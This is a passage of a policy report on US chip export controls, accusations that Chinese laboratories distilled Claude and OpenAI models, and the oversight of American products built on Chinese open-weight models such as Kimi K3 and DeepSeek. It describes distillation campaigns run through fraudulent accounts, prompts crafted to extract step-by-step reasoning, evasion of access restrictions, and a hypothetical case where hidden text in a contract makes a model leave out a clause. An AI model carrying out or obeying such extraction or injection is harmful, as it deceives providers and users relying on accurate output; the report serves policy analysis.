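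The controls can still affect the startup through the next model. If Moonshot AI cannot get enough advanced chips to train Kimi K4, that model will come out later or be weaker. A startup that built its product on K3 can keep running K3, but by then its competitors may be using a much better American model. In 2026 American companies and officials also tried to cut Chinese laboratories off from the answers of American models, which they say those laboratories depend on.

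### The accusations

Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. It complains that competitors secretly distilled Claude through accounts that broke Anthropic's terms of service and its restrictions on access from China.

That report, published on February 23, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On September 10, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers, listed in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

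| Developer | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | accused again |

Many of these requests were meant to extract Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than an answer alone because another model can learn the method from it. Infobae reports that Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the results. DeepSeek's earlier requests had a wider range of purposes, including getting Claude to grade answers so that another model could learn from the grades, and finding censorship-safe ways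 to answer politically sensitive questions.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same accounts. It says the metadata identified specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

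In September, Anthropic made a claim that matters directly to startups. It said Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It said DeepSeek had done something similar with requests that arrived through certain programming tools. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals and multinational companies, and that Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers it was forwarding their requests.

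If this is right, a startup that bought directly from Moonshot may have had its prompts passed to a third company, and a startup comparing Kimi with Claude may sometimes have compared Claude with itself. Neither problem could affect a startup running the published weights on its own servers.

OpenAI has made narrower accusations. In February it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to the national security law site Just Security. It later said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The statement, as reported, does not say that Moonshot directed the effort.

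The US government backed the companies' accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. It lists the American models that each company targeted and calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

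### Kimi K3 and the denials

In July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House said that Moonshot had used "covert" methods to build the model from Anthropic's Fable. This was the most specific official accusation about a single model, though the Los Angeles Times notes that the White House did not say the methods were necessarily illegal.

The dates make it unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had only that time to collect Fable's answers, train on them and prepare a release. That might be enough for some late post-training, but not for building a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

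Anthropic's own September report also gives the accusation little support. Anthropic (2026) says only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. According to Infobae, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the model's defences were too strong. If this is that case, the report includes no example of Moonshot using Fable. The report covers only selected cases, so the White House may have had other evidence. And Moonshot could have learned a great deal from Opus, the Anthropic model to which it allegedly sent most of its customers' requests.

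Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot could have made real advances in architecture and also trained K3 on Claude's answers, so its statement doesn't settle the question Anthropic raised. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September report. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American government's accusations as having no basis in fact or law.

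Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Anthropic sells a competing product and has long supported export controls, and it argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for them. The accusations give the administration a reason to impose sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said could follow. Moonshot wants customers and investors to believe that it can keep improving without Claude, and Beijing wants to avoid new restrictions.

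The February report includes no logs or account records that outsiders could check, although Anthropic says it shared technical evidence with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Large-scale distillation still seems very likely to have taken place. OpenAI and three government agencies describe the same practice, and it would be odd for Anthropic to invent counts as specific as 770,609 exchanges by Z.ai in ten days. However, the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records, so their advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

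### How much distillation helped

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model gained from them. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. But post-training uses far less text, and carefully worked solutions to hard problems can matter much more there than their volume suggests. So those 300 billion tokens could be a minor supplement or the main reason a model is good at programming.

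The counts also depend on what Anthropic has detected. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told two senators in June that Alibaba was behind 28.8 million exchanges since April, through 25,000 fake accounts. The September report puts the number at 151 million from May to July, through 3,500 accounts. Even at the reported peak of almost 3 million a day, the additional 122 million exchanges would have taken more than 40 days. Either Alibaba stayed near that peak for much of the early summer, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed or counted differently.

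To measure the contribution properly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and compare the results. Only the developer has the data to do that, and no Chinese laboratory has a reason to publish it. Benchmarks can't substitute for the experiment, because if Qwen solves a programming task the way Claude does, it may have learned from Claude, or both may have learned from the same public code.

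Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. This is certainly true of the filters that run alongside Claude, since nobody can copy those from its answers. But a distilled model can learn to refuse requests if its developer includes examples of refusals in the training data. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so a Chinese laboratory can train a model to do this.

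### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but for years they could apparently rent time on them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of the chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting counted. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became large buyers and sold computing power to Chinese customers over the internet, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

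Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also seem to have bought chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese companies had been buying these chips "very likely at scale", according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. BIS clarified on May 31, 2026, that such sales needed a licence, but its guidance let existing data centres keep using the chips they already had.

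BIS's rule on remote access, in force since November 19, 2026, closes much of the gap. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule treats a customer as Chinese if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. Hiring a company elsewhere to do the training doesn't avoid it either, because the rule reaches customers who train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. The rule also covers Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

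BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is a combined 12 million TPP, equivalent to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 223 of its newer B300s, according to National Law Review. Separate data centres count together if they work as a single system.

That is enough for a good deal of post-training. Harvey used about 150 B300 chips to turn Kimi K3 into Tenet, which comes to 8.1 million TPP, or two thirds of the threshold. Whether it is enough to train a new model from scratch depends on the model. A common rule of thumb is

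training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. For 16-bit operations, 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second at peak. If the chips manage 40% of that in practice, a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time, as Kimi K2 does, would take about 111 days to train on 15 trillion tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens would take two and a half years.

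So a Chinese laboratory that stayed just under the threshold could still train a model like July 2025's Kimi, but not a much larger one in time to compete. The calculation leaves out failed runs, experiments and the chips needed to serve customers, which also count towards the threshold.

### Licences and the February date

BIS reviews applications case by case and has not announced a general presumption of refusal. The only exception is for systems that recommend products or content without generating anything new. Suppliers also have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre can't or won't identify them, the supplier must resolve the doubt before selling, or BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese use.

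The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre that was supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies before November 19 has 90 days to get a licence to continue. In guidance issued on December 1, BIS gave the deadline as February 17, 2027, VOA reports. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. A data centre might therefore have to cut off a Chinese customer because BIS has not yet decided on its application.

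The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is an American company. This should slow construction of new data centres in the places where Chinese laboratories had been renting.

National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported. The rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company from renting those chips. AnJie Broad says the text leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If it applies to the combined total, two laboratories renting 400 H100s each would exceed it.

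BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. It previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and it backed a bill that would give it power over remote access. Congress hasn't passed that bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing law supports all of the rule. A data centre that loses a large Chinese customer would have a strong reason to test BIS's authority in court.

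The rule requires nothing of an American startup that runs Kimi on American servers, but a startup that buys directly from Moonshot is more exposed. The threshold covers chips used to serve customers as well as chips used for training, so if Moonshot loses rented capacity, it may have to choose between serving customers and training models. It had already suspended new subscriptions in July because demand for K3 had nearly exhausted its capacity.

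### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The reports of delays come mostly from anonymous sources. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond. In November it instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

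A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. K4 would arrive around January 2027 on the usual schedule, but the person estimated that it could slip to the middle of that year. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters either.

These accounts are plausible but have little evidence behind them. The chip rule took effect in the month Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, so it can't explain why the model was already late. The remaining explanations are distillation safeguards, which rest on one unnamed source, and the ordinary difficulty of training a model four times as large as the last one. Moonshot's forecast is based on losing all overseas capacity, but BIS may grant some licences, and another source said Moonshot was trying to rent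 more capacity in Europe. The rule would still cover those rentals if they exceeded the threshold.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking answers from American models would first slow the smaller updates between major versions, because those answers mainly help with post-training. He expects the loss of rented chips to have a later effect, on the long initial training runs for flagship models. Moonshot may have found a partial way round the blocking, since one of Reuters' sources said it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta after Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to copy. If so, safeguards at only two laboratories will mostly shift distillation to other companies' models.

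Longer gaps between releases would matter to a startup even if each new model were no further behind the best American model than before. Suppose each new Kimi is six months behind on the day it comes out. If releases come every six months, the lag grows to 12 months just before the next release and averages nine. If they come every 12 months, it grows to 18 months and averages 12.

However, startups aren't tied to one developer, and customers of model-routing services already change models every few weeks. If K4 is late, startups can switch to the next DeepSeek or Qwen model. The rule would leave them with noticeably worse choices only if it slowed several Chinese laboratories at once.

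### Training on Huawei's chips

Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on rented Nvidia chips than other laboratories do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips. Chan thinks developers who have already adapted their software will have a head start.

Several companies have now trained models on Chinese chips. Global Times reports that China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips for every stage of training Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters. It also reports that Meituan, a delivery company, trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. ByteDance has said it completed the initial training of its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

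This is state media promoting a national industry, but it is fair evidence that training on Chinese chips is possible. It doesn't show what the training cost or that the resulting models can match the best ones. Xing4.1 is a tenth the size of Kimi K3, and none of the Chinese models that American startups use most appears on the list. Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

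Huawei's Ascend chips may help sooner with serving customers than with training, which is harder. On December 1 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on them. According to Global Times, each chip brought in about $17.60 an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. That figure is revenue before costs, but it suggests that the service is commercially useful. Serving customers from Ascend chips also leaves DeepSeek more Nvidia capacity for training.

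American companies also face legal risk from Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS advised in May 2025 that using them "risks violating" its regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Running a model on Nvidia hardware does not seem to count as using Ascend chips, even if the model was trained on them. It is less clear whether a startup is using the chips when it sends prompts to a Chinese service that runs on them, so a cautious lawyer might advise buying from an American host.

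### DeepSeek and the Entity List

In 2025, a committee of several government agencies approved a more targeted measure, which would add DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. The administration has not acted on it, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A senior State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services.

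Listing would require American suppliers to get a licence before exporting goods, software or technology to DeepSeek. BIS usually refuses such applications, though BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) notes that exporters can always apply. Listing would not forbid an American startup from downloading DeepSeek's weights, running them or selling a product built on them, and it would not affect copies that American hosts already have.

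A startup that buys from DeepSeek directly would have to be more careful about what it sends. The list doesn't ban payments, but a prompt can contain unpublished source code or technical designs, and sending those to a listed company might count as an export. Some hosts and corporate customers would probably also drop DeepSeek voluntarily if it were listed, since few companies want to justify using a blacklisted developer's product to their clients.

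Treasury sanctions that freeze a company's assets would go much further, because they generally forbid Americans to do any business with the company. Moonshot's licence requires large K3 hosts to sign an agreement. If sanctions made signing it unlawful, those hosts might have no legal way to keep offering K3 commercially, even though they already have the weights.

### China's draft export controls

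In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including model weights. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the restrictions would apply to core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Important data means, broadly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

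Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the size condition. It's less clear whether they meet the data condition, which is defined so loosely that the ministry could apply it to nearly any large collection of Chinese text or to very little. A smaller model like GLM-5.4 would qualify only through the rankings. One ranking measure is usage, so a model could come under the controls by becoming popular abroad. Chinese models held most of the top places on OpenRouter in November.

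The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect weights that startups have today. For new open-source exports, the ministry promised simplified procedures such as automatic licences, but the government could later stop granting those licences automatically.

The proposal would also let foreign customers freely use restricted models through apps, websites and online services, while treating the running of a restricted model on servers abroad as an export. American companies that worry about data prefer an American host, but for a closed Chinese model, Beijing's rules would make it easier to use the developer's service directly.

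The restrictions were still a proposal when Bloomberg reported them. A temporary requirement to register exports of the same technologies took effect on October 16. It also covers deals already under way, including licensing agreements with foreign companies.

### Which government could interrupt supply

Beijing could cut off future models more simply than Washington, by telling Moonshot or Alibaba not to publish the weights. Washington can't compel a Chinese company to publish, but it can slow training, and it has more power over the American hosts through which many startups use Chinese models.

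Beijing currently seems less likely than Washington to interrupt supply. President Xi Jinping championed open-source AI at a summit in Shanghai in July, Chinese companies want foreign customers, and the draft controls make open releases easier than other exports. Washington has already acted, with a deadline in February, and the June suspension of Fable 5 showed that it would take even American models off the market at short notice.

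The administration's record on China is inconsistent, though. It left DeepSeek off the Entity List, and in January 2026 BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers case by case. BIS's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Over the next year or so, if a Chinese model is late or a Chinese developer reduces its service, American policy is the more likely cause. A sudden end to open releases would more likely come from Beijing, or from developers who decide they can earn more by keeping their best models closed.

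### Did the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. In December, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, according to Global Times. DeepSeek's price increases and Moonshot's suspended subscriptions also suggest a shortage. Years of restrictions on the best chips have probably contributed to it, although American laboratories also complain of too little capacity when demand grows quickly.

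Most 2026 estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, but nobody knows how much of that gap the export controls caused. The controls' record so far is also a poor guide to what stricter ones would do, because until November Chinese developers could easily get around them by renting chips.

Anthropic argues that distillation explains much of Chinese labs' apparent progress, and that this progress is therefore not evidence against export controls. That may be correct, but it makes the case for controls hard to test, because supporters can attribute a wide gap between American and Chinese models to the controls and a narrow one to distillation.

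Comparing the laboratories is a better test. If the November rule works mainly by taking away rented chips, Moonshot and Alibaba, which rent more chips, should fall further behind their usual schedules than DeepSeek and Z.ai. So far the only reported delay is at Z.ai, which suggests that something other than the rule caused it. Release dates and CAISI's evaluations should give a much clearer answer by mid-2027.

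Some direct evidence supports the claim that export controls pushed Chinese laboratories towards efficiency. Yan said that MiniMax had redesigned its entire system because computing power was scarce, and that M4 was 55 times as efficient as the company's system of two months earlier. A laboratory with plenty of chips might not have done this, but price competition creates the same incentive, and American companies with far more chips have also worked hard to make their models cheaper to run. Just Security adds that Chinese efficiency did not come from engineering alone, since a laboratory that copies an American model's answers avoids some of the work of producing them.

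There is less evidence that controls caused the open releases. The argument is that a developer without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its weights so that other companies can run the model on their own chips. That fits Moonshot, which ran short of capacity in July. But Meta and Mistral led open development before the Chinese laboratories did, and neither faced American limits on buying chips. Publishing weights also lets Chinese developers reach foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in China, and they would want those customers however many chips they had.

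## July to December 2026: oversight of products built on Chinese models

Chip controls may delay the next Kimi or DeepSeek model, but they don't affect the copies that American companies already run. Oversight of those copies has to work through the companies that adapt, host and use them, each of which controls only part of the finished product.

### One product, four companies

Tenet, the legal model that Harvey and Fireworks AI adapted from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, illustrates how oversight works for a product built on a Chinese model. It is still a research preview, so this example assumes that Fireworks hosts a finished version and a law firm uses it to review contracts.

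| Company | Can test | Sees | Can correct | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, the developer | K3 and its training data | Nothing the law firm does | Later versions of K3 | Permission under its licence, but not the weights |
| Harvey, which adapts K3 | Tenet, but not K3's training data | Requests that pass through its product | Tenet, with filters or more training | Tenet |
| Fireworks, the host | Any model it runs | Requests and answers, as far as its contracts allow | Its own software and filters | Access through its servers |
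| The law firm, the deployer | Tenet's results on its own cases | Its own use | Its instructions and checks | Its own use |

Suppose a researcher discovers that text hidden in a contract can make K3 leave a clause out of its summary. Tenet may have inherited the weakness, or Harvey's training may have removed it, and only testing Tenet would show which. Moonshot could publish corrected weights, but that wouldn't change Harvey's copy. Harvey could quickly add a filter, but repeating its whole training on the new weights would cost about another $1.1 million for the chips alone, at the rental price assumed earlier. Fireworks could take Tenet offline. The law firm could have someone reread the contracts, but only if it heard about the problem, and no federal law written for AI requires Moonshot, Harvey or Fireworks to tell it.

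General law still applies. Lawyers must do competent work and protect their clients' secrets whatever software they use. Harvey and Fireworks must honor their contracts and may not deceive customers about what they sell. Moonshot is subject mainly to Chinese law. The law firm therefore has the heaviest duties, though it knows the least about how the model was made.

With a closed model, OpenAI or Anthropic does most of the first three companies' work. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) points out that developers of closed models can test them, monitor misuse and keep improving one centrally managed version. A government agreement with such a developer affects every product that uses the model, but an agreement with Moonshot would lose most of its effect once Moonshot published the weights.

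### Open models' exemption from White House testing

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials explained the programme to American AI companies at a closed meeting on August 4. They said its tests would not apply to open-weight models, including those of Chinese rivals, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times.

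The White House did not publicly state the exemption and had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The exact wording is therefore unknown, and news reports describe it differently. Hess describes an exemption for open-weight models made by American companies, while Bloomberg explicitly includes Chinese ones. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, could reconcile the two accounts. It reports that the programme covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities, which would exclude every open model and every Chinese one.

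The government also gave no public reason for sparing Chinese models. Speaking about its general approach, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours" after its approval. Those are reasons to keep the programme voluntary and to be lenient with Nvidia or Meta, but they don't explain why the government would want to know less about Chinese models such as Kimi.

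There are two more practical explanations, though officials offered neither. First, a Chinese laboratory has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the US government, so including it in a voluntary programme might have achieved nothing. Second, the administration had said in June that the tests were for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, according to *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試*, a report by Taiwan's United Daily News. Twelve days before the meeting, British and American testers had found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at such attacks.

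That second explanation soon weakened. On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which by Z.ai's own figures was much better than K3 at exploiting software flaws. Xinhua's sources said that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jumped, and CNN reported that the exclusion held "at least for now". GLM-5.3 would have been an obvious candidate for such a review.

Under the exemption, CAISI can still download open weights and test them without anyone's permission, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But the government gives up the chance to test models before release, which matters more for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall published weights after a bad result. The exemption also affects American developers more than Chinese ones, because OpenAI would probably have submitted a successor to gpt-oss if the government had asked, while Moonshot probably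 would not have submitted K4.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the administration for describing the framework to a few companies but not to the public, calling this a serious loophole in federal oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company would gain if its open competitors faced the same delays it does, but that doesn't affect the argument that open weights can't be recalled once released.

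Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Bloomberg reports that AI companies would have a significant say in its safety reviews. Brokers obey their regulator because they must be members to do business. Moonshot would presumably not join an American body, so to bring Kimi under its oversight the government would have to require companies that host models to join, as well as those that develop them. It was unclear in August whether the proposal would become part of the testing programme.

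### The order against DeepSeek

The government has gone much further in restricting its own purchases. On October 19 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order for civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on July 24, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the date as June 26. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

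The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude technology from its purchases and systems on security grounds. Several agencies and states had already banned DeepSeek from official devices. The new order applies to all civilian agencies and, more importantly for startups, also covers other companies' products.

Most of the reasons DHS gave concern DeepSeek's own service. The service stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it, and collects personal details when users open an account. Prompts from officials or contractors could reveal sensitive information. CyberScoop notes that some of these privacy concerns would apply to American models too. If an American company ran the weights on its own servers, DeepSeek would receive none of this data.

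DHS also warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS cited research that had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but the app is separate software, so its flaws are not evidence about the weights. DHS had better evidence available in CAISI's 2025 finding that attackers could easily hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models, though that finding was about older versions. MeriTalk reports that DHS was also worried about inaccurate, biased or harmful answers, which a model can produce on any server.

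The order is therefore broader than most of its reasons justify. DHS could fairly answer that a complete ban is easier to enforce than checking how every supplier has set up its servers, and that agencies have plenty of alternatives. That answer is persuasive for government systems, but would be less so for private companies, which have to pay more if they lose a cheap model.

### Products developed using DeepSeek

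Agencies must remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK notes that the purchase ban is worded more narrowly, covering only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. But Reuters reports in The Straits Times (*US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*) that agencies also may not buy third-party services built on DeepSeek. The difference hardly matters in practice, since an agency would have to remove such a product as soon as it bought it.

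The scope of "developed using" matters more. The phrase clearly covers an assistant that sends its requests to DeepSeek V4, even if V4 runs on an American server, and almost certainly covers a model post-trained from V4's weights. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers is also a DeepSeek product. But if an American startup trained its own Llama model on R1's answers, the result would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, and a lawyer could argue either way. Read literally, the phrase might even cover ordinary accounting software whose programmers used a coding tool that runs on DeepSeek.

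The order also names only one developer, DeepSeek, so a startup could switch to Kimi, Qwen or GLM and keep selling to the same agency. Yet in September three federal agencies had named the makers of all these models in their advisory on distillation, and the reasons DHS gave about Chinese law apply equally to those companies.

The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders for their own systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the orders define the banned products differently, and that the civilian order is broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek. So a startup's adapted model might be unacceptable to the Department of Education but not clearly banned at the Pentagon, which is odd if the aim is to protect the most sensitive systems.

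### What a government supplier has to find out

A contractor whose contract contains the relevant clause must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied the government with DeepSeek products or products made with DeepSeek. The inquiry covers anything used to perform the contract and anything from a subcontractor, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A contractor that finds such a product must report it within three business days. Within ten business days, it must then describe how it is dealing with the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*.

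A startup would need to know at least:

- which base model each of its AI features uses, and which other models' answers went into training it
- whether its router can switch to a DeepSeek model when the first choice is busy
- what its subcontractors and software suppliers use
- whether its own staff used DeepSeek for work on the contract, such as writing code

The federal clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the company already has, and it does not require an audit. This keeps the cost manageable for a small supplier but makes the answers less reliable. A startup that used Cursor's Composer 2 on the day of its release had no information showing that the model was built on Kimi. If Cursor had built it on DeepSeek instead, an honest inquiry by the startup would not have revealed that.

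Agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order was dated July 24, so that period ended on September 22, almost four weeks before the order became public. A startup that first read about it in October would have been too late to ask its agency customer to apply. CyberScoop instead describes the rule as 60 days' advance notice, in which case the agency could still have applied. The secretary has to review the order every year.

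The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the government. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 would have banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The ban would have excluded France's Mistral as well as Qwen. GSA removed it in June after companies objected.

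The final clause, in effect since October 19, applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It covers data protection, notice of model changes and incidents, and deletion of data when the contract ends. Contractors must pass some requirements on to subcontractors that handle the data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may be responsible even if they don't control the underlying model.

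A startup that sells an assistant based on Kimi K3 could therefore meet both sets of rules, but it would need information from its host and perhaps from Moonshot. The host has a commercial reason to help, but Moonshot may not answer, and once the weights are public, the startup may have no contract that entitles it to an answer.

### The House investigation

Private companies have so far faced political pressure but no ban. On April 29, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why, and what contact they had with the models' developers. They also wanted the employees involved to give a briefing in person (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

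The chairmen's first statements were sweeping. Moolenaar said the two companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", and the letter to Airbnb described Chinese models as "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. It is hard to classify a customer service agent for holiday rentals as critical infrastructure. Moolenaar also told Semafor that the models introduce "hidden vulnerabilities". Tests have found weaknesses users might not notice, but no evidence that developers planted them.

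The chairmen were more measured in a later letter to DoorDash. They acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models because the models are capable, cheap and easy to customise, and because they reduce dependence on a few American suppliers. They called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" and for better American open models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. They also described their talks with Airbnb and Anysphere as productive.

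The committees published their findings on November 20 under the heading *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The 50-page report draws on hearings, agency advisories, briefings from the three companies, and classified briefings that the public can't check. Its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. The report also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). That would extend the government's ban on DeepSeek to all Chinese developers, while leaving most private use legal.

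The committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American companies installed widely before the government decided it was unsafe. They warn that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. But replacing Huawei equipment meant sending people to thousands of sites, whereas customers of Vercel's gateway move work between models every month. The comparison fits adapted models better. Harvey could not replace Kimi K3 without training Tenet again, and a company that has built a product around such a model may delay replacing it for a long time.

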